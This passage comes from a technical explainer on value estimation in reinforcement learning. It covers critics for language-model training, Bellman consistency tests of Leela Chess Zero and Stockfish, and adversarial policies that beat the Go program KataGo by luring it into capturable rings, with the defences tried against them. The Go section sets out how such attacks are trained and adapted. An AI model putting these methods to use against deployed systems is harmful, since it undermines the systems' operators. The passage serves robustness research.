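| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The three value-estimation components made a large difference, and using a badly trained critic was far worse than using none. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics in general, because VAPO also uses an extra loss to imitate its own correct answers. That loss is unrelated to value estimation and added about 6 points. Neither study compared its repaired critic with sampled values, so the exam scores are only indirect evidence that the estimates became more accurate.

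### Making the language model itself satisfy the equation

A language model can also serve as its own value function. Before it picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yurun Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these logits as Q-values and trains them to satisfy a Bellman equation over a whole answer.

They start from an objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference version of itself, with β setting the size of the penalty. The equation is close to path consistency, except that the penalty replaces the bonus for random choices. For a problem x and an answer y, the best policy satisfies

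V(x) + log π(y|x) = reward/β + log π_ref(y|x)

V(x) is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits for the first token. TBRM trains the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides.

As with path consistency, the data must contain different choices. If every recorded answer to a problem had the same reward, the model could satisfy the equation by changing V(x) without changing its probabilities. GRPO also needs answers with different rewards, but unlike TBRM, it needs them in the same batch.

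*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies TBRM to arithmetic and says that using whole answers avoids the double-sampling problem. But that problem arises only in random environments, where the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same text, so the problem would not arise even without using whole answers.

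Because TBRM works with whole answers, it needs only the final reward, and errors at individual tokens can cancel. Yurun Yuan and colleagues prove that the learned policy is still nearly optimal, whichever policy produced the data, if the network can represent the optimal Q-values, the loss is close to its minimum and there is enough data. The bound on the policy's shortfall grows with the square root of a coverage measure C, which compares how often the learned policy and the data reach each state and action.

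They emphasize that C compares individual states rather than whole episodes, which avoids exponential growth in many environments. It doesn't avoid that growth in text generation, because the last state contains the entire answer. If the learned policy gives each of the 1,000 tokens in its typical answers a probability 1 percent higher than the old policy did, C is about 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 21,000. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the data come from a policy very close to the learned one. The experiments don't test the guarantee on other data, because they generate new answers from the current model at every step.

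The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the averages of the six scores:

| Method | Answers per problem in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

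TBRM scored about one point higher than PPO or GRPO when it used the same number of answers. With one answer per problem, it also needed a third less memory than PPO. The differences are small and the answers were at most 2,048 tokens long, so the results do not show how the method would perform on the long reasoning on which PPO failed.

Good scores also do not show that the trained model satisfies the equation. The experiments set β to 0.002. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the equation requires the model's odds of giving the right answer rather than the wrong one to be e⁵⁰⁰ times the reference model's. Training probably stops far short of this, and the equation sets the direction of the updates.

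### Critics away from their training data

Several studies from 2026 measured the accuracy of critics again. *Hista and Numca* (2026) builds a benchmark of partial answers from different kinds of reasoning and estimates their reference values by sampling many continuations. On this benchmark, PPO's critics regularly collapsed to a simple baseline and gave no useful guidance. This result agrees with the VinePPO measurements and extends them beyond two sets of mathematics problems.

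*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the most direct test of how critics generalize. It compares an ordinary critic with a generative one, which generates text to reach its estimate, after training both on the same mathematics problems. On problems similar to the training data, the generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower. Its advantage grew as the test problems became less similar, and on the harder AIME problems its error was less than half the ordinary critic's. The language model trained with the generative critic also increased its lead over one trained with VC-PPO as training went on. The researchers attribute this to the ordinary critic becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. If they are right, Monte Carlo targets correct the bootstrapping bias but don't solve the problem of generalization.

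Another approach, used in *Le Critique* (2026), gives the critic a reference solution or the results of other answers to the same problem, which the language model doesn't receive. This extra information could make the critic's task easier during training, but it must be available for every problem.

There is less evidence outside ordinary text generation. *ProAct* (2026) reports that critics in long interactive tasks often have high variance and destabilize training, and replaces them with Monte Carlo estimates. *LightningRL* (2026) trains a model that writes text in blocks by removing noise. Adding a critic lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.3 to 80.7 percent. The paper suggests that the critic's errors may have been large enough to turn positive advantages negative, but leaves this for future work.

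### Research models and commercial systems

These measurements come from published experiments, mostly on openly available models, though a few developers have also described their own practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 with GRPO, which does not use a critic. ByteDance's VC-PPO paper mentions an internal model that was trained with VC-PPO and scored 74 on AIME, but it does not describe the rest of the model's training or compare its critic's predictions with sampled values.

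Neither disclosure contains a measurement of value error in a commercial system. The research results cannot show how large it is, because a critic's accuracy depends heavily on its initialization, its training targets and how far the policy has moved since. A company with more computing power could also avoid most of this error by sampling many continuations at each step. The published work does not establish which of these methods other companies use, or how accurate their value estimates are.

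## Consistency tests of chess and Go programs

A chess player in check sometimes has only one legal move. Making that move cannot change who is winning, so a program should rate the position the same before and after it. Comparing the two ratings directly tests whether the program satisfies the Bellman equation. The test works even for a program that plays better than any human, because nobody has to know the correct rating of either position.

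Chess gives no reward until the game ends, and there is no discounting. If V is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, the equation for best play by both sides is

V(s) = max over legal moves of −V(s′)

The minus sign is needed because the players alternate, and a position that is good for one is equally bad for the other. When there is only one legal move, there is no maximum to take, and V(s) = −V(s′). This holds for any policy's values, because every policy has to make that move. If a program rates such a position at 0.4 for White and the next one at 0.1 for Black, at least one rating is wrong.

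### Forced and recommended moves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) ran this test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the simplest way to combine them is to subtract the probability of a loss from that of a win. Evaluations therefore run from −1 to 1, and a position with a 50 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of losing gets 0.3.

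The researchers used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games and let Leela examine 400 positions, called nodes, for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. They also tested the moves Leela recommended when there was a choice of moves. If a recommended move is the best one, playing it should leave the evaluation nearly the same, apart from a small drift as the game becomes less uncertain. The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than a given amount, after allowing for the change of player.

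| Move | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a change of 0.5 means the estimated chance of winning moved by 25 percentage points. A change that large occurred in about 40 of the 400,000 forced moves. A single such failure can decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could then checkmate.

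### The effect of search

These evaluations do not come from the network alone. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, evaluates each new position with the network, and averages the results that follow each move. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move test with different amounts of search:

| Nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
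|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

The first hundred nodes of search removed most of the large failures, and progress was slower after that. An eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

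The program is therefore much more consistent than its network, although the first row probably exaggerates the difference. Without search, the recommended move is the network's first guess, and if that guess is bad, the evaluation should drop. Forced moves would have avoided this problem, but the researchers varied the amount of search only for recommended moves.

Search can also create a mismatch when the network has made no mistake. These tests evaluated a position by the value of its best move, and the search calculated a move's value by averaging over everything it tried after that move. Suppose that after a forced move the opponent has two replies, worth 0.8 and 0 to the opponent, and the network rates both correctly. If the first search spends three quarters of its effort on the better reply, it values the forced move at −0.6 for the player making it. After the move, the position is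 evaluated by the better reply alone, which is worth −0.8 to that player, so the test records a change of 0.2. Some of the smaller failures may have this cause.

With recommended moves, the two searches also differ in depth. The first divides its 400 nodes among several moves, while the second uses all of them on positions after the chosen move. This may partly explain why recommended moves failed more often than forced ones.

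Monroe and Chalmers (2024) tested how well such values work without tree search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, they trained a similar network on 500 million recorded self-play games, then had it evaluate the position after every legal move and play the move with the best value. It reached an estimated rating of 2385, compared with 2299 for an earlier network that they describe as grandmaster-level. The values evidently rank moves well in ordinary games, though playing strength does not measure how closely they satisfy the Bellman equation.

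### Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues ran the same tests on Stockfish, another superhuman program, which uses a faster evaluation and examines many more positions than Leela. They gave it enough search to match Leela's strength. With a neural network evaluation, Stockfish needed 81,000 nodes, and its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 0.8 percent of forced moves. With an older evaluation written by hand, it needed 4.1 million nodes, and the rate was 0.4 percent. Cutting the older version's search to 81,000 nodes raised the rate to 1.9 percent, so more search improved consistency here too.

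These rates are not comparable with Leela's. Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its confidence is high enough, which exaggerates the changes in its evaluations. Leela reports one only when it has found a forced checkmate.

Stockfish's evaluations can also agree with each other for a long time and still be wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. For more than 100 moves, Stockfish's evaluation corresponded to a better than 99 percent chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw. Comparing successive winning chances during those moves would have revealed almost no inconsistency.

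### How Leela learned its values

The targets Leela learned from determine what the chess results show about training. According to *Chessformer* (2026), Leela usually trains on games it plays against itself. One output of the network learns to predict the moves that the search chose, and another, the value output, learns to predict the outcome. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives the same account of T82, a later network than the one in these tests. Under this procedure, the value output learns by Monte Carlo regression.

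The project has also used other targets. In 2018, a developer who writes as Cyanogenoid (2018), in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, recommended training on the search's value for a position as well as on the final result. The run history in Leela Chess Zero's *Unsorted docs from GitHub wiki* shows that a run called T52, from 2019 or earlier, used the target

ratio × q + (1 − ratio) × z

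where q is the search's value and z is the result of the game. If the ratio is 0.5, the search gave 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the target is −0.2. Since q comes from the network's own estimates of later positions, this is a form of bootstrapping, but each target combines hundreds of positions instead of looking one step ahead. Cyanogenoid warned that q alone might feed back on itself until the values became nonsensical. Mixing in real results anchors them.

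The network that Fluri and colleagues tested comes from T80, a training run that began in April 2022. The ratio for that run is not in the project's history, so its values may have been learned from game results alone or from a mixture.

In either case, the tests show that a program not trained on one-step targets can come close to satisfying the Bellman equation on ordinary positions, as expected if its values are accurate. Training on game results also encourages agreement across a forced move, since the positions before and after it come from the same game and so have the same result with opposite signs. The tests do not measure how well training on one-step targets generalizes.

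Search values are also useful when a game has no result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small project that cuts off very long games and trains on the value from a full search of the last position. To check these targets, the project played some games past the limit. With a later version of the network, the search's squared prediction error was 0.193, while an estimate based on counting the remaining pieces had an error of 0.388.

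### Looking for failures

The forced-move test used positions from human games, which give a good estimate of how often failures occur in normal play but not of how many exist. Fluri and colleagues examined this difference with another check, based on symmetry. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. This check tests invariance rather than the Bellman equation, because neither the original position nor the transformed one leads to the other.

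They generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side and compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions. The largest difference was above 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and above 0.5 in 0.09 percent.

The researchers then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly kept the positions where Leela's evaluations were least consistent, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. With Leela using 1,600 nodes, the paper reports up to nine times as many failures as random sampling found. The improvement was limited to large differences. Counting all differences above 0.05, the rate was about 9 percent, compared with 15 percent in the random sample.

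### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

An opponent in a game can do this kind of searching. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, also learns by playing itself, and its value output is trained to predict who wins those games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

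The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround and capture it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. The table lists KataGo's search level in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

| KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
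| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. It still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted a win with over 99 percent confidence. The prediction then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. On the scale from −1 to 1, the estimate fell by about 1.98, from about 0.98 to the result of −1, and nearly all of that drop came in a few moves. Before those moves, each estimate agreed with the next, as Stockfish's did during the fortress, so a test of consecutive positions would have missed the problem.

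Some of KataGo's early confidence may have been justified. Perfect play could perhaps have saved the ring until shortly before its capture, in which case KataGo lost a good position by playing bad moves. But Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's evaluations of these ring positions are badly wrong, which explains why it did not defend in time.

This failure resembles extrapolation error in offline learning, except that KataGo could generate as many new games as its developers could pay for. But it played all of them against itself, and self-play evidently did too little to teach it how such rings get captured. Bootstrapped training targets cannot explain the failure, because the value output learned from the final results of games.

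Two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker beat Leela Zero in 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

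In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08 percent of its self-play games to begin from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

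Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after it had run for longer and also tested two others. In one, which lasted nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional network had trouble recognizing large rings because it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

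| Defended program | Program's search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four of these attackers capture rings of stones. Another attacker used a different trick to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

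The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo won most games against each earlier attacker in the series when it used at least 16 visits. A newly trained attacker, which used less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. More search stopped some attacks almost completely, but others still worked.

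The transformer's losses show that convolutional networks do not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only equally strong copies of itself gains little from exploring odd positions. They did not test this by training a Go program another way, but they suggest methods that use a varied population of opponents.

They also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. The new attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human who knows how to stop one can stop the others just as easily, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.
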